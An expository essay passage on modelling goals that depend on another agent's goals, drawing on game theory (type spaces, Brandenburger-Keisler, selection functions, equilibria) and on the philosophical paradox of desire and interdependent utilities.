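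Some goals about other people are also hard to express with types. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) points out that in a standard game of this kind, a player's type includes beliefs about the other players' types but not about their strategies. Suppose Ana wants to surprise Ben by doing whatever he least expects. Her success depends on what he believed she would do, which his type doesn't include.

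### A space of all possible beliefs

A modeller who lists only a few types may leave out the one that describes the real Ben. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed how to include every type at once, as far as beliefs are concerned. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* explain the construction level by level. It starts with the basic facts that the players are unsure about, such as which of three goals Ben has. A player's first-level belief is a probability distribution over these facts. The second-level belief is a distribution over combinations of the facts and the other player's first-level beliefs, and so on. A sequence with one belief from each level is called a *belief hierarchy*.

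Although each level refers only to the ones below it, Mertens and Zamir proved that we don't need a further level on top of them all. The complete hierarchies can themselves serve as the types in a Harsanyi game, and games with a finite number of states can approximate any such game. Game theorists call the set of all these types a *universal type space*.

Cantor's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a probability distribution is much more constrained than an arbitrary set. The real line has more subsets than points, but there are no more ordinary probability distributions over it than points. Mertens and Zamir relied on topological assumptions, which concern how close types are to each other. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) proved that a universal space exists without them. But some restriction is still necessary. Brandenburger and Keisler report in *An Impossibility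 Theorem on Beliefs in Games* that Martin Meier has shown there is no universal space if players must be able to assign a probability to every set of types.

A universal type space doesn't necessarily contain everything Ben might want. Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2009), in *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability*, note that Mertens and Zamir allow the basic facts to include the players' utilities. The space can therefore include anything Ana might believe about Ben's goal, anything he might believe about hers, and so on. But if the basic facts allow only {1,2}, {1,3} and {4} as Ben's goal, the space contains all possible beliefs about those three goals and no fourth goal. Mertens and Zamir's result concerns beliefs about what people want, and doesn't provide a complete list of goals that refer to other goals.

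### An impossible combination of beliefs

Brandenburger and Keisler found that even beliefs can't be complete if the players are able to think about too much. They use the word *assumption* for a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all of that person's other beliefs. With Ana and Ben as the players, they show that the following situation is impossible:

*Ana believes that Ben assumes that Ana believes that Ben's assumption is wrong.*

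Suppose Ana thinks that Ben assumes "Ana believes that Ben's assumption is wrong". If she does believe that his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so she considers his assumption right and doesn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't believe that it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she considers his assumption wrong after all. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

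To turn this into a theorem, Brandenburger and Keisler give each player a set of states. Each of Ana's states determines which of Ben's states she considers possible, and each of Ben's does the same for hers. A player assumes a statement about the other if it is true in exactly the states the player considers possible. A model is complete for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about one player is true in some state, the other player assumes it in some state. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which includes "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", and can express what each player considers possible.

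An earlier result by Brandenburger applied Cantor's theorem to languages that can describe every set of states. The newer theorem also covers languages with only countably many statements, so the problem doesn't come just from having too many beliefs. At least one of six simple statements always causes it. The six include "Ben considers everything possible" and "Ana believes Ben's assumption is wrong." *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) relates the paradox to the scheme behind Cantor's theorem, which earlier authors had not managed to extend to two people.

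Brandenburger and Keisler also find several ways to avoid the contradiction. Suitable models exist if a player only has to believe each statement, and it needn't be the player's strongest belief. They also exist if the players can't use "not". Such players can say that Ana considers it possible that Ben is in a state in which he considers her actual state possible, but they can't deny it.

The requirement also causes no difficulty if it applies to only one of the players. We can make Ana's assumptions about Ben complete by giving her one type for each non-empty set of his states. Similarly, the table of twelve pairs causes no difficulty because Ana's goal refers to Ben's, but none of his candidate goals refers to hers.

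Brandenburger and Keisler write only about beliefs, but their proof mainly uses the fact that each state of one player picks out a set of the other player's states. We can read this set as the states that would satisfy the first player, instead of the states that player considers possible. The same proof then shows that no model can include, for both players, every achievable goal about the other's state that its first-order language can describe. It doesn't show that any particular pair of goals is impossible. Whether two goals that refer to each other are possible depends on whether we can solve for them together.

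### Types that include preferences

Other theorists have built types directly from preferences. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) reviews this work, which began with a 1996 paper by Larry Epstein and Tan Wang. In Galeazzi and Marti's version, a type describes how a player would choose among bets whose results depend on the other player's action and type. Each type therefore includes preferences that depend on the other player's preferences.

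Whether these preferences can include a hinderer's depends on the conditions they have to meet. Bergemann and colleagues report that Epstein and Wang kept a weak form of *monotonicity*. Under the usual form, replacing one of a bet's possible results with a better one can't make the bet less attractive. A hinderer breaks the usual form, because whether state 4 is better than state 1 depends on what Ben wants. Alfredo Di Tillio dropped monotonicity in 2008, but assumed a finite number of outcomes.

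Galeazzi and Marti describe a player by a *choice function*, which takes any finite list of options and returns the acceptable ones. They don't require players to rank their options, because some reasonable ways of choosing don't produce a consistent ranking. In their example, Ida has four actions, u, m, c and d, and wants to minimize her greatest expected regret. Regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got. Her greatest expected regret is 3 for u, m and c, so she accepts any of them. Without u, it falls to 1.5 for c but stays at 3 for m, so she accepts only c. No single ranking of the actions explains both choices.

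Galeazzi and Marti construct a universal space that contains every coherent hierarchy of choice functions. They avoid the size problem by allowing only bets with finitely many results, and by limiting which facts about the other player a bet can depend on. For example, a bet can depend on which options the other player would choose from a given list, such as whether Ben would choose only state 1 or 2 if offered all four end states. The space can therefore include an Ana who prefers states 3 and 4 if he would, and other states if he wouldn't.

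The closest match to a goal rule comes from *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, in which Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) study situations where people care about each other's intentions. A type describes a person's observable characteristics and personality, including attitudes such as being generous to kind people but not to selfish ones. Gul and Pesendorfer define a canonical space of these types and give a condition for when a modeller's collection of types is equivalent to part of it. They also use the framework to distinguish true generosity from generosity that is only a means to another end.

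Bergemann and colleagues build a different space, for people who maximise expected utility. Its first level describes what a person wants overall, its second describes what the person wants given what others want overall, and so on. In their main example, an object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 90 to both of two people. Each gets a private signal, high or low, that is right two times out of three. Someone with a high signal would pay 60 for the object. The same person would pay 20 for a promise of the object that holds only if the other person's signal is low, and 40 for one that holds only if it is high. The first level records the 60, and the second records the 20 and the 40.

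We can describe Ana in the same way. Suppose she is a hinderer and thinks Ben's three candidate goals are equally likely. At the first level, she prefers states 2, 3 and 4 overall, because each gives her a two-thirds chance of success, while state 1 gives her one-third. We can see that she cares what Ben wants only at the second level, where she prefers any of the other three states to state 4 if his goal is {4}.

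Bergemann and colleagues leave out what a person would want in situations the person considers impossible, because they are interested in what an observer can learn from how people play games. The 2017 version of *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability* proves that an observer can tell two types apart in this way exactly when their hierarchies differ. Suppose Ana is certain that Ben's goal is {1,2}. She then wants state 3 or 4, whether she is a hinderer or just hates the new road. The two Anas differ only in what they would want if Ben's goal were {4}, which both consider impossible, so their hierarchies are the same. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Gul and Pesendorfer's types include what a person would want if other people were different, so the hinderer and the Ana who hates the road have different types.

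## How does a particular interaction turn such a goal into a definite set?

In any one interaction, Ben has a particular goal, so Ana's goal rule gives a particular set. If she is a hinderer and his goal is {1,2}, her rule gives {3,4}. This is an ordinary goal set, and a planner can use it without information about where it came from.

Suppose Ana has three possible moves. The world ends in state 1 if she waits, in state 2 if she phones someone, and in state 3 if she writes a letter. A planner that receives the goal set {3,4} will choose the letter. If Ben wanted {1,3}, the rule would return {2,4} and the planner would choose the phone call. If he wanted {4}, the rule would return {1,2,3} and any of the three moves would achieve the goal. The usual test for conflict also works, since {1,2} and {3,4} don't overlap.

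The set is definite even if Ana doesn't know what it is, although she can't deliberately aim for it until she finds out. But substitution requires that "Ben's goal" refer to just one set, which it may not if Ben changes his mind during the interaction or misunderstands what he is choosing between.

### Starting, current and informed goals

Suppose Ben wants {1,2} when the interaction begins. We could judge Ana by that goal, his *starting goal*, or by his *current goal*, the one he has when the interaction ends. The table shows three ways the interaction could go if Ana is a hinderer.

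| What happens | End state | Ben's goal at the end | Ana, judged by the starting goal | Ana, judged by the current goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana steers the world to state 3 | 3 | {1,2} | succeeds | succeeds |
| Ana talks Ben into wanting {1,3} and leaves the world alone | 2 | {1,3} | fails | succeeds |
| Ben changes his own mind, and Ana steers the world to state 3 | 3 | {1,3} | succeeds | fails |

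In the second row, Ana succeeds only because she has changed what Ben wants, which is the shortcut we saw with enlarged states. If we judge her by the current goal, this is as good as any other way to succeed. It may also be the easiest, because talking to Ben can take less effort than moving the world from state 2 to state 3. Her best option is to give him a goal that is hard to achieve. Of the three candidates, she should prefer {4}, which leaves her three of the four states, though a goal that no state satisfies would be even better.

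A helper can take the same shortcut. If the world is heading for state 4 and Ben wants {1,2}, Ana can persuade him to be content with state 4. Ideally for Ana, he would want all four states, because then she could never fail. We might call this manipulation, but changing what someone wants isn't always wrong. A friend who helps an injured runner care about something other than running may be doing the kindest thing available. And if Ana is a hinderer and makes Ben long for something he can't have, he may well feel hindered. So the current-goal version isn't plainly mistaken, but it treats all these cases alike.

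The starting-goal version prevents the shortcut, because Ana can't change what Ben wanted in the past, but it also ignores honest changes of mind. Suppose Ben asks Ana to book him a skiing holiday, then breaks his leg and decides to stay at home. The starting-goal version would still require Ana to book the skiing holiday.

A compromise is to use Ben's current goal unless Ana changed it. This works for the broken leg, but not if Ben changes his mind because Ana truthfully tells him that there is no snow, since she would still have to book the holiday. If we instead accept any change that results from true information, a hinderer can choose which truths to tell him. To distinguish persuasion from manipulation, the modeller has to use histories that record how Ben changed his mind, and then decide which causes are acceptable.

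We could instead judge Ana by Ben's *informed goal*, which is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts. Suppose he wants state 1 or 2 because he thinks both would shorten his journey to work, but only states 1 and 3 would. His current goal is {1,2} and his informed goal is {1,3}. If a helper brings about state 2, Ben gets what he asked for but still has a long journey. A hinderer judged by the informed goal would succeed by bringing about that same state.

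In this example, it may be simpler to say that Ben wanted a shorter journey all along and was wrong about which states would provide it. Other information would change what he wants for its own sake. If Ben learned that the new road would destroy a wood, he might stop caring about his journey. What he would want could then depend on which facts he learned, and perhaps on the order he learned them in. An onlooker also can't find out his informed goal just by asking him, because he doesn't have the information yet.

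Each version gives a definite set, but the sets can be quite different. If Ben's starting goal is {1,2}, his current goal is {1,3} and his informed goal is {4}, Ana can't make him fail on every version at once, because her three goal sets as a hinderer have no state in common. The modeller therefore has to choose a version before substituting.

### Goals that lapse with their reasons

When Ben changes his mind, a hinderer judged by his current goal should change her target, but she also needs to keep a target long enough to carry out a plan. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) addresses this balance for agents in general by setting out when an agent can drop a goal. In the simplest case, an agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent can also hold a goal for a particular reason, and may then drop the goal if it comes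 to believe the reason is false. For example, someone going out to buy a cake for Ben's party can turn back on hearing that Ben has cancelled the party, even though the shop still has cakes.

As a hinderer, Ana wants {3,4} relative to the fact that Ben wants {1,2}. If she learns that he now wants {1,3}, she no longer has that reason and can drop {3,4}. Without this condition, she would keep trying to reach state 3 or 4 until she succeeded or gave up hope, just like the other Ana, who wants those states because she hates the new road.

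Choosing between the versions of Ben's goal now means choosing between reasons. The reason "Ben wanted {1,2} at the start" can't lapse, because nothing that happens later makes it false, though Ana may discover that she was wrong about it. "Ben wants {1,2}" lapses when he changes his mind. "Ben would want {1,2} if he knew the facts" lapses only if Ana learns something new about what an informed Ben would want.

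This account also explains why Ana should settle on a definite set instead of consulting her goal rule at every step. Cohen and Levesque built on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described three roles of intentions in practical reasoning. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve, rules out conflicting plans, and leads the agent to check whether its actions have worked and try again if they haven't. Once Ana intends to reach state 3 or 4, she can look for a way to get there, refuse an invitation that would leave the world in state 2, and send a second letter if the first goes astray.

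A goal held relative to a reason differs from a goal rule because whether Ana drops the goal depends only on her beliefs. If Ben changes his mind in secret, she goes on pursuing {3,4}. She may reach state 3 and think she has succeeded, but he now wants {1,3}, so she has failed by her goal rule. Dropping {3,4} also doesn't give her a new target. She would replace it with {2,4} only if she had a standing wish to hinder Ben. In Cohen and Levesque's account, that wish can be part of the reason for {3,4}, so she would drop {3,4} if she forgave him.

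### Quantifiers and selection functions

What counts as success can depend on the available choices, what other people do and the rules of the interaction, as well as on another person's goal. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, by the computer scientists Jules Hedges and Paulo Oliva and the economists Evguenia Winschel, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn, offers a very general way to describe such goals. It adapts ideas from proof theory, the branch of logic that studies mathematical proofs.

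Let X be the set of moves open to a player and R the set of possible outcomes. A *context* is a function p from X to R, which gives the outcome that each move would produce. Ana's three moves give her the context

p(wait) = 1, p(phone) = 2, p(write) = 3.

Given a context p, a *quantifier* φ returns φ(p), the set of outcomes that the player counts as good in that context, and a *selection function* ε returns ε(p), the set of moves that the player counts as good. Both are *higher-order* functions because the context they take as input is itself a function. The name "quantifier" comes from logic, where "for some" and "for all" also take a function as input. For example, "for some" takes a function that marks each thing as true or false, and returns "true" if the function marks at least one thing as true.

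In the special case of ordinary utility maximisation, the outcomes are amounts of utility, the quantifier is *max*, which returns the highest amount the player can get, and the selection function is *argmax*, which returns the moves that produce it. But players don't have to maximise anything. The paper gives the example of a restaurant customer who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the wines cost 20, 30 and 50 dollars, the customer orders the one at 30. If the 50-dollar wine is sold out, the customer orders the one at 20, although the one at 30 is still available. No fixed set of good prices describes these choices, but a single quantifier does, because it returns {30} for the first menu and {20} for the second.

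The wine customer needs to know only which prices are available. A quantifier is *context-independent* if its result depends only on the set of outcomes that the player's moves can produce, and *context-dependent* if its result also depends on which move produces which outcome. Suppose someone can earn one sum of money honestly or a larger sum by fraud. An honest person may count the smaller sum as good. If we swap the two sums, the same person will prefer the larger one, even though the available sums are the same.

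An outcome may also be good under a quantifier even if no move leads to it. For example, someone may want a million dollars but have no way of getting it. A selection function *attains* a quantifier if the moves it returns always lead to outcomes that are good under that quantifier.

### The beauty contest

The same paper works through the contest in which three judges vote for A or B and the majority decides. One judge might only want to have voted for the winner. Once the other two have voted, we know which outcome each of this judge's possible votes would produce.

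| The other two votes | What this judge's vote does | Good votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | A wins either way | {A} |
| B and B | B wins either way | {B} |
| One for each | This judge decides the winner | {A,B} |

The judge's motive is the same in all three rows, and each row turns it into a definite set. In mathematics, a *fixed point* of a function p is an input x for which p(x) = x. Here that means a vote x which results in a win for x, so the judge's selection function, called *fix*, returns the fixed points of the context:

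fix(p) = {x : p(x) = x}.

If a context has no fixed points, fix returns every move. This can't happen under majority rule, but it can if the candidate with fewer votes wins. If the other two judges vote for different candidates, whichever candidate the third judge votes for loses. Both votes are equally bad, so fix returns {A,B}. A vote in this set is only as good as the alternatives, whereas every member of a goal set counts as success.

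In this contest the moves and the outcomes are both {A,B}, so fix can also serve as a quantifier. The paper calls it context-dependent, but this shows only when there are at least three candidates. Suppose that in one context the candidate the judge votes for always wins. In another, a vote for A elects A, but a vote for B elects C and a vote for C elects B. All three outcomes are available in both contexts, but fix returns {A,B,C} in the first and only {A} in the second. With two candidates, fix always returns exactly the outcomes that are available, so as a quantifier it counts any possible winner as good.

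This matters when we ask which combinations of votes are stable. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own move. To extend this idea to other kinds of player, we hold everyone else's moves fixed and work out what each of the player's own moves would produce. This is the player's *unilateral context*. We can then define two kinds of equilibrium:

- In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, the actual outcome is one of the good outcomes in every player's unilateral context.
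- In a *selection equilibrium*, every player's actual move is one of the good moves in that player's unilateral context.

Suppose all three judges want to vote for the winner, and their votes are (A,A,B), so A wins. The first and second judges each face one vote for A and one for B, so both outcomes are good for them. The third judge faces two votes for A, so the set of good outcomes is {A}. A's win is a good outcome for every judge, so the votes form a generalised Nash equilibrium. But they don't form a selection equilibrium, because the third judge voted for B when the only good vote in that context was A.

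Selection equilibrium gives the sensible answer, since the third judge wanted to be on the winning side and isn't. All eight combinations of votes are generalised Nash equilibria, because with two candidates the quantifier counts any available outcome as good. Only (A,A,A) and (B,B,B) are selection equilibria. The paper reports that its authors were misled by their intuition and noticed the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium only when they used a computer program to list the equilibria of such games.

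Every selection equilibrium is also a generalised Nash equilibrium, and for players who maximise utility the two are the same. More generally, Hedges and colleagues state in their 2015 version of the theory, where they call a generalised Nash equilibrium a quantifier equilibrium, that the two coincide if every player's selection function is *closed*. A selection function is closed if, whenever it selects a move, it also selects every other move that leads to the same outcome. The third judge's selection function isn't closed, because both votes lead to a win for A but only a vote for A puts the judge on the winning side.

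The two papers also consider judges who want to be in the minority, whom they call "punks". If all three judges are punks, the selection equilibria are the six combinations in which one judge votes differently from the other two. The two in the majority don't get what they want, but neither can get it by switching sides alone, because the judge who switched would join the third judge in a new majority.

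Selection equilibrium doesn't remove every implausible result. Suppose the first judge prefers A and the other two want to vote for the winner. The selection equilibria then include (B,A,A) and (B,B,B), in which the first judge votes for B despite preferring A. These are stable only because the other two judges vote for the same candidate as each other, so the first judge's vote can't change the winner.

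### What a context leaves out

Hedges and colleagues explain that the rules of the game and the other players' moves determine the context. The other players' goals aren't part of it and can affect it only by affecting what those players do, as when a judge's preference for A leads to a vote for A. So although a context takes in a whole interaction at once, that doesn't make Ana's goal of hindering Ben a quantifier.

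A quantifier can't describe a hinderer's goal, because it must return one set for each context. Suppose Ben has already made his move, and Ana can wait, phone or write, which lead to states 1, 2 and 3. Her context is then the same whatever Ben wants. But to hinder him, she needs {3} if he wants {1,2}, {2} if he wants {1,3}, and {1,2,3} if he wants {4}. The set she needs depends on Ben's goal, which is also why no fixed set of world states describes her goal.

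The difficulty disappears if the outcomes also include Ben's payoff. This is normal in game theory, where an outcome often consists of one payoff for each player. Let Ben's payoff be 1 if he achieves his goal and 0 if he doesn't. Ana's three moves then lead to these outcomes, each written as an end state followed by Ben's payoff:

| Ana's move | If Ben wants {1,2} | If Ben wants {1,3} | If Ben wants {4} |
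|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Phone | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Write | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

The three columns are now three different contexts, and one quantifier works for all of them. It returns the outcomes with the lowest payoff for Ben, which are (3, 0) in the first column, (2, 0) in the second and all three outcomes in the last. A helper's quantifier returns the outcomes with the highest payoff for Ben, and neither quantifier has to change when Ben's goal changes.

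But the modeller needed to know Ben's goal to fill in the table. Adding his payoff to the outcome is another way to enlarge the states, and it has similar drawbacks. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* leaves games of incomplete information, such as Harsanyi's, to future work. The method also works only if Ben's payoffs are settled before we work out Ana's. If his payoffs also depend on hers, the two goals refer to each other and we have to solve for both at once.

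Quantifiers are therefore more general than goal rules in that they can describe goals that depend on the available choices or on other people's actions, as well as players who don't maximise anything. But they are less general in that they can't describe a goal that depends directly on what another player wants, unless the modeller writes that player's payoffs into the outcomes.

### Translating these games into payoffs

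Section 6 of the 2014 paper shows how to turn any game with selection functions into an ordinary game with payoffs. For each combination of moves, a player gets 1 if their move is among the good moves in their unilateral context, and 0 otherwise. The selection equilibria of the original game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the new one, as long as every selection function always returns at least one move.

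If every player gets 1, nobody can do better, so the combination is a Nash equilibrium. If some player gets 0, that player has at least one good move available. The player's unilateral context depends only on what the others do, so switching to that move doesn't change it. The move is therefore still good after the switch, and the player's payoff rises to 1. So a combination in which anyone gets 0 is not a Nash equilibrium.

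When three judges all want to vote for the winner, the combination (A,A,B) gives them payoffs of 1, 1 and 0. The third judge can get 1 by switching to A. Applying the translation to all eight combinations produces each judge's goal set, which we previously had to sort by hand.

The paper says that context-dependent quantifiers can go "far beyond" what utility functions can model. For judges who want to vote for the winner, this is true only if an outcome is defined as just the winner's name. If an outcome is the full list of votes, ordinary payoffs reproduce all the selection equilibria. The advantage of selection functions is that they express the player's motive and can be reused in other games.

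Hedges and colleagues illustrate this with a couple who are each going to either the ballet or a football match. Both want most of all to be together, but she prefers the ballet and he prefers the football. Her selection function selects the moves that bring them together at the ballet or, if there are none, any move that brings them together. Suppose the couple agree that if he is alone at the football, he will join her at the ballet. This changes the outcome of one combination of choices, so a modeller who uses payoffs has to revise the payoff table. The two selection functions stay the same, because the couple's motives haven't changed.

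Payoffs are still useful for studying players who choose at random. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. Whatever they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side, so the game has no selection equilibrium. If we translate the game into payoffs, we can apply John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In this game's equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

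### Later work on the framework

In the beauty contest, everyone moves at once. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (Escardó and Oliva, 2022) deals with games in which players take turns and the available moves depend on earlier ones. Each position in the game has a quantifier. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the outcome is −1 if X wins, 1 if O wins and 0 for a draw, so the quantifier is min when X is to move and max when O is. To find the best outcome for the player about to move, we work out what each move would lead to if both players then played their best until the end of the game. The other player's goal thus affects the context through the replies we expect.

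Escardó and Oliva also describe Anti-Tic-Tac-Toe, in which both players try to avoid getting three in a row. The rules and outcomes stay the same, but the two quantifiers change places. We can see the difference between a hinderer and an ordinary opponent by supposing that only X tries to lose. An ordinary opponent still wants three noughts in a row, so O's quantifier stays max, and the two players now want the same result. If O is a hinderer who wants X to fail at whatever X is trying to do, O's quantifier has to change to min. The modeller has to make that change by hand, because a quantifier takes outcomes as its input, not the other player's quantifier.

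In that paper, a selection function returns a single move, even if several are equally good. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) uses a more general definition, under which a selection function can return a set of moves.

Once every player has a definite quantifier, standard search methods apply, such as *alpha-beta pruning*, which game-playing programs use to avoid examining moves that can't affect the result. Suppose a player who wants a high score has found a move worth 6. While examining another move, the program finds that the opponent has a reply that holds the score to 5. It can ignore the opponent's other replies to that move, since the player already has something better. Escardó and Oliva (2026), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations*, build this method into the quantifiers. In their small example, the search examines 18 of the 36 possible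 ways to play the game. For noughts and crosses, it evaluates 39 times fewer games than an exhaustive search. They prove that the method always finds the same best outcome and line of play as an exhaustive search, and they have checked the proof by computer. The shortcut relies on the opponent wanting a low score. An opponent who wanted something else might choose one of the skipped replies, which could lead to a score above 6.

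*A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) considers players who accept approximately good moves. A move is approximately good in a context if it would be exactly good in another context whose payoffs differ from the real ones by at most a small amount ε. For example, suppose two moves are worth 10 and 9, and ε is 0.5. Changing each payoff by 0.5 could make both moves worth 9.5, so the second move is approximately good. When each player has a finite number of moves, we can approximate a simultaneous game by approximating each player separately.

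This might help when Ana knows Ben's payoffs only roughly, though it works better for payoffs that vary by degrees than for all-or-nothing goals. If Ben's payoffs can only be 1 or 0, an ε below 0.5 makes no difference to which moves are good for Ana, and an ε of 0.5 makes every move approximately good. Mistaking {1,2} for {4} changes Ben's payoff from 1 to 0 in states 1 and 2 and from 0 to 1 in state 4, so it also isn't a small error in this sense.

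Other researchers have developed programming languages based on selection functions. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two prisoners can each cooperate or defect. Each is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The program starts with both cooperating and repeatedly changes one prisoner's choice if that reduces that prisoner's own loss. After two steps, both defect. The paper points out that replacing the part of the program that makes these choices with one that reduces the prisoners' total loss would lead both to cooperate. Each prisoner's choice would then take the other's loss into account, which is possible because the game's outcomes include both losses.

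## What happens when two agents' goals refer to each other?

So far, Ana's goal rule has taken Ben's goal as input and returned a set of world states. If Ben's goal also refers to Ana's, we can't settle either goal first. We have to look for two sets, one for each agent, such that each agent's rule returns that agent's set when given the other's.

Let A be Ana's goal set and B be Ben's. The pair is *consistent* if Ana's rule returns A when Ben's goal is B, and Ben's rule returns B when Ana's goal is A. Suppose each wants only to help or hinder the other.

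- If both are helpers, we need A = B. Any set will do, as long as they share it.
- If both are hinderers, we need A = S ∖ B and B = S ∖ A. These two equations are equivalent, so Ana can have any set, as long as Ben has all the other states.
- If Ana is a helper and Ben is a hinderer, we need A = B and B = S ∖ A. Then A = S ∖ A, which is impossible, because a state would be in A exactly when it was not in A.

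With four end states, two helpers have 16 consistent pairs, and so do two hinderers. A helper and a hinderer have none.

Having 16 solutions is also a problem. The online discussion *Taking into account another's preferences* gives the example of two people who each want to do whatever the other wants. If two such people end up in state 2, we can say without contradiction that both succeeded, or that both failed. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, compares a similar case to the sentence "This sentence is true", which we can consistently call true or false. He suggests that there may be no fact of the matter. With two hinderers, exactly one succeeds in each state, but nothing determines which.

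The same reasoning applies to a longer circle, in which Ana's goal refers to Ben's, Ben's to Carla's, and Carla's back to Ana's. A helper succeeds exactly when the next agent in the circle succeeds, and a hinderer succeeds exactly when the next agent fails. An odd number of hinderers therefore leads to a contradiction, and an even number leaves every state undecided.

People usually want other things as well, which can determine who succeeds in some states. Suppose an interaction can end in one of four states. Ana wants it to end in state 1 or 2 with Ben succeeding, and Ben wants it to end in state 1 or 3 with Ana failing. In state 4, both fail. In state 2, Ben fails, so Ana fails too. In state 3, Ana fails, so Ben succeeds. Only state 1 is contradictory, because there Ana succeeds exactly when Ben does, and Ben succeeds exactly when Ana fails. If the interaction can't end in state 1, their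 goals determine who succeeds in every possible outcome.

### The paradox of desire

We saw from the size argument that Ben can't have a goal he achieves exactly when he fails to achieve it. The same contradiction arises with two agents if the helper's goal is for the hinderer to achieve its goal, and the hinderer's goal is for the helper to fail. Philosophers know both versions from a debate about welfare, where a popular theory holds that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want.

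Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a man called Epimenides with just two desires. He wants an apple, with intensity 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with intensity 10. If this second desire is satisfied, his life scores 10 − 5 = 5, which means it goes well, so the desire isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, his life scores −10 − 5 = −15, which means it goes badly, so the desire is satisfied.

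In Bradley's next example, the contradiction spans two days. On Tuesday, someone is a hinderer, whose only desire is that Wednesday not go well. On Wednesday, the same person is a helper, whose only desire is that Tuesday went well. In Skow's two-person version, A wants only that B be well off, and B wants only that A be badly off.

One reply is that nobody can have such desires. Chris Heathwood, whose argument Bradley discusses, pointed out that a person who wants most of his desires to fail can cause a contradiction whatever we think about welfare. Everyone therefore needs a solution to that paradox, and Heathwood expects the same solution to work for the theory of welfare. Skow explains that the solution might rely on an account of desire on which to have a desire is to be disposed to bring about some possible worlds and not others. On that account, nobody can desire that this very desire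 fail, even if a hypnotist has convinced him that he does, because no consistent division of the worlds matches it.

Bradley objects that wanting one's life to go badly seems quite possible, and is paradoxical only if we accept the theory that the reply is meant to defend. Skow adds the case of someone who wants salty peanuts with intensity 20, is eating some, and also wants, with intensity 10, to be badly off. This is consistent, since his welfare is 20 − 10 = 10 and his desire to be badly off is frustrated. As he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens. Once it falls below 10, the contradiction appears, and the reply implies that he must suddenly stop wanting to be badly off, although it seems to him that only his appetite has changed. Skow finds it even harder to believe that two people can't have the pattern of desires in his example of A and B.

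Another reply is to restrict which desires count towards welfare. We might exclude desires about one's own desires, but Bradley thinks a smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes is better off when the craving goes. Excluding desires about one's life as a whole wouldn't remove the contradiction between Tuesday and Wednesday, because it doesn't involve any such desires.

We can avoid part of this dispute in Ana and Ben's case. Each has a goal rule and can act on it. Ana can ask Ben what he would like, and Ben can look for ways to upset her. But there is no pair of goal sets that we could use to judge whether they succeeded.

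Skow's own solution is to let people get what they want to a greater or lesser degree. In his example, a man's other desires contribute −6 to his welfare, and he wants to be badly off with intensity 10. Let W be his welfare, and suppose it can range from −20 to 20. In the simplest version, the degree to which he gets his wish is −W/20, which is 1 when his life is as bad as possible and −1 when it is as good as possible. Then

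W = −6 + 10 × (−W/20),

and the solution is W = −4. He gets his wish to degree 0.2, which raises his welfare by 2 but still leaves him badly off. A solution exists for any range, and for any other rule that makes the degree fall continuously as welfare rises.

We can do the same for a helper and a hinderer. If 1 is complete success and 0 is complete failure, a helper has U_A = U_B and a hinderer has U_B = 1 − U_A. The only solution is that both succeed to degree ½. This solution isn't available to agents with goal sets, who can only succeed or fail. Skow accepts that his theory rules out desires with a sharp cut-off, and doubts that we can tell by reflection whether we have any. His reply therefore replaces all-or-nothing goals with goals that can be met to a degree.

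### Solving for two utilities

Economists have studied such goals as *interdependent utilities*, which are utilities defined in terms of one another. In the simplest system,

U_A = a + xU_B
U_B = b + yU_A.

Here a and b are what Ana and Ben get from their own circumstances, which we can call their *own payoffs*. The number x measures how much Ana cares about Ben's utility, and y how much he cares about hers. Positive numbers represent affection and negative numbers represent hatred. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_A = a + xb + xyU_A, so

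U_A = (a + xb)/(1 − xy), and similarly U_B = (b + ya)/(1 − xy),

provided that xy is not 1. The table shows some results for a = 4 and b = 2.

| x | y | xy | U_A | U_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no solution | no solution |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2.67 | −3.33 |

In the top row, Ana and Ben are each happier because the other is happy. If Ana's own payoff rises by 1, Ben's utility rises by 0.5, which raises hers by another 0.25, and so on. In total, her utility rises by 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ..., or about 1.33. In the second row, they hate each other, and Ben's utility is 0 because he loses half of Ana's utility of 4, which cancels his own payoff of 2. The third row has the same utilities as the second because Ana's liking or hating Ben makes no difference when his utility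 is 0.

The third and fourth rows had no solution with sets. When one person likes the other and the other hates them in return, xy is negative, so 1 − xy can't be zero and there is always exactly one solution.

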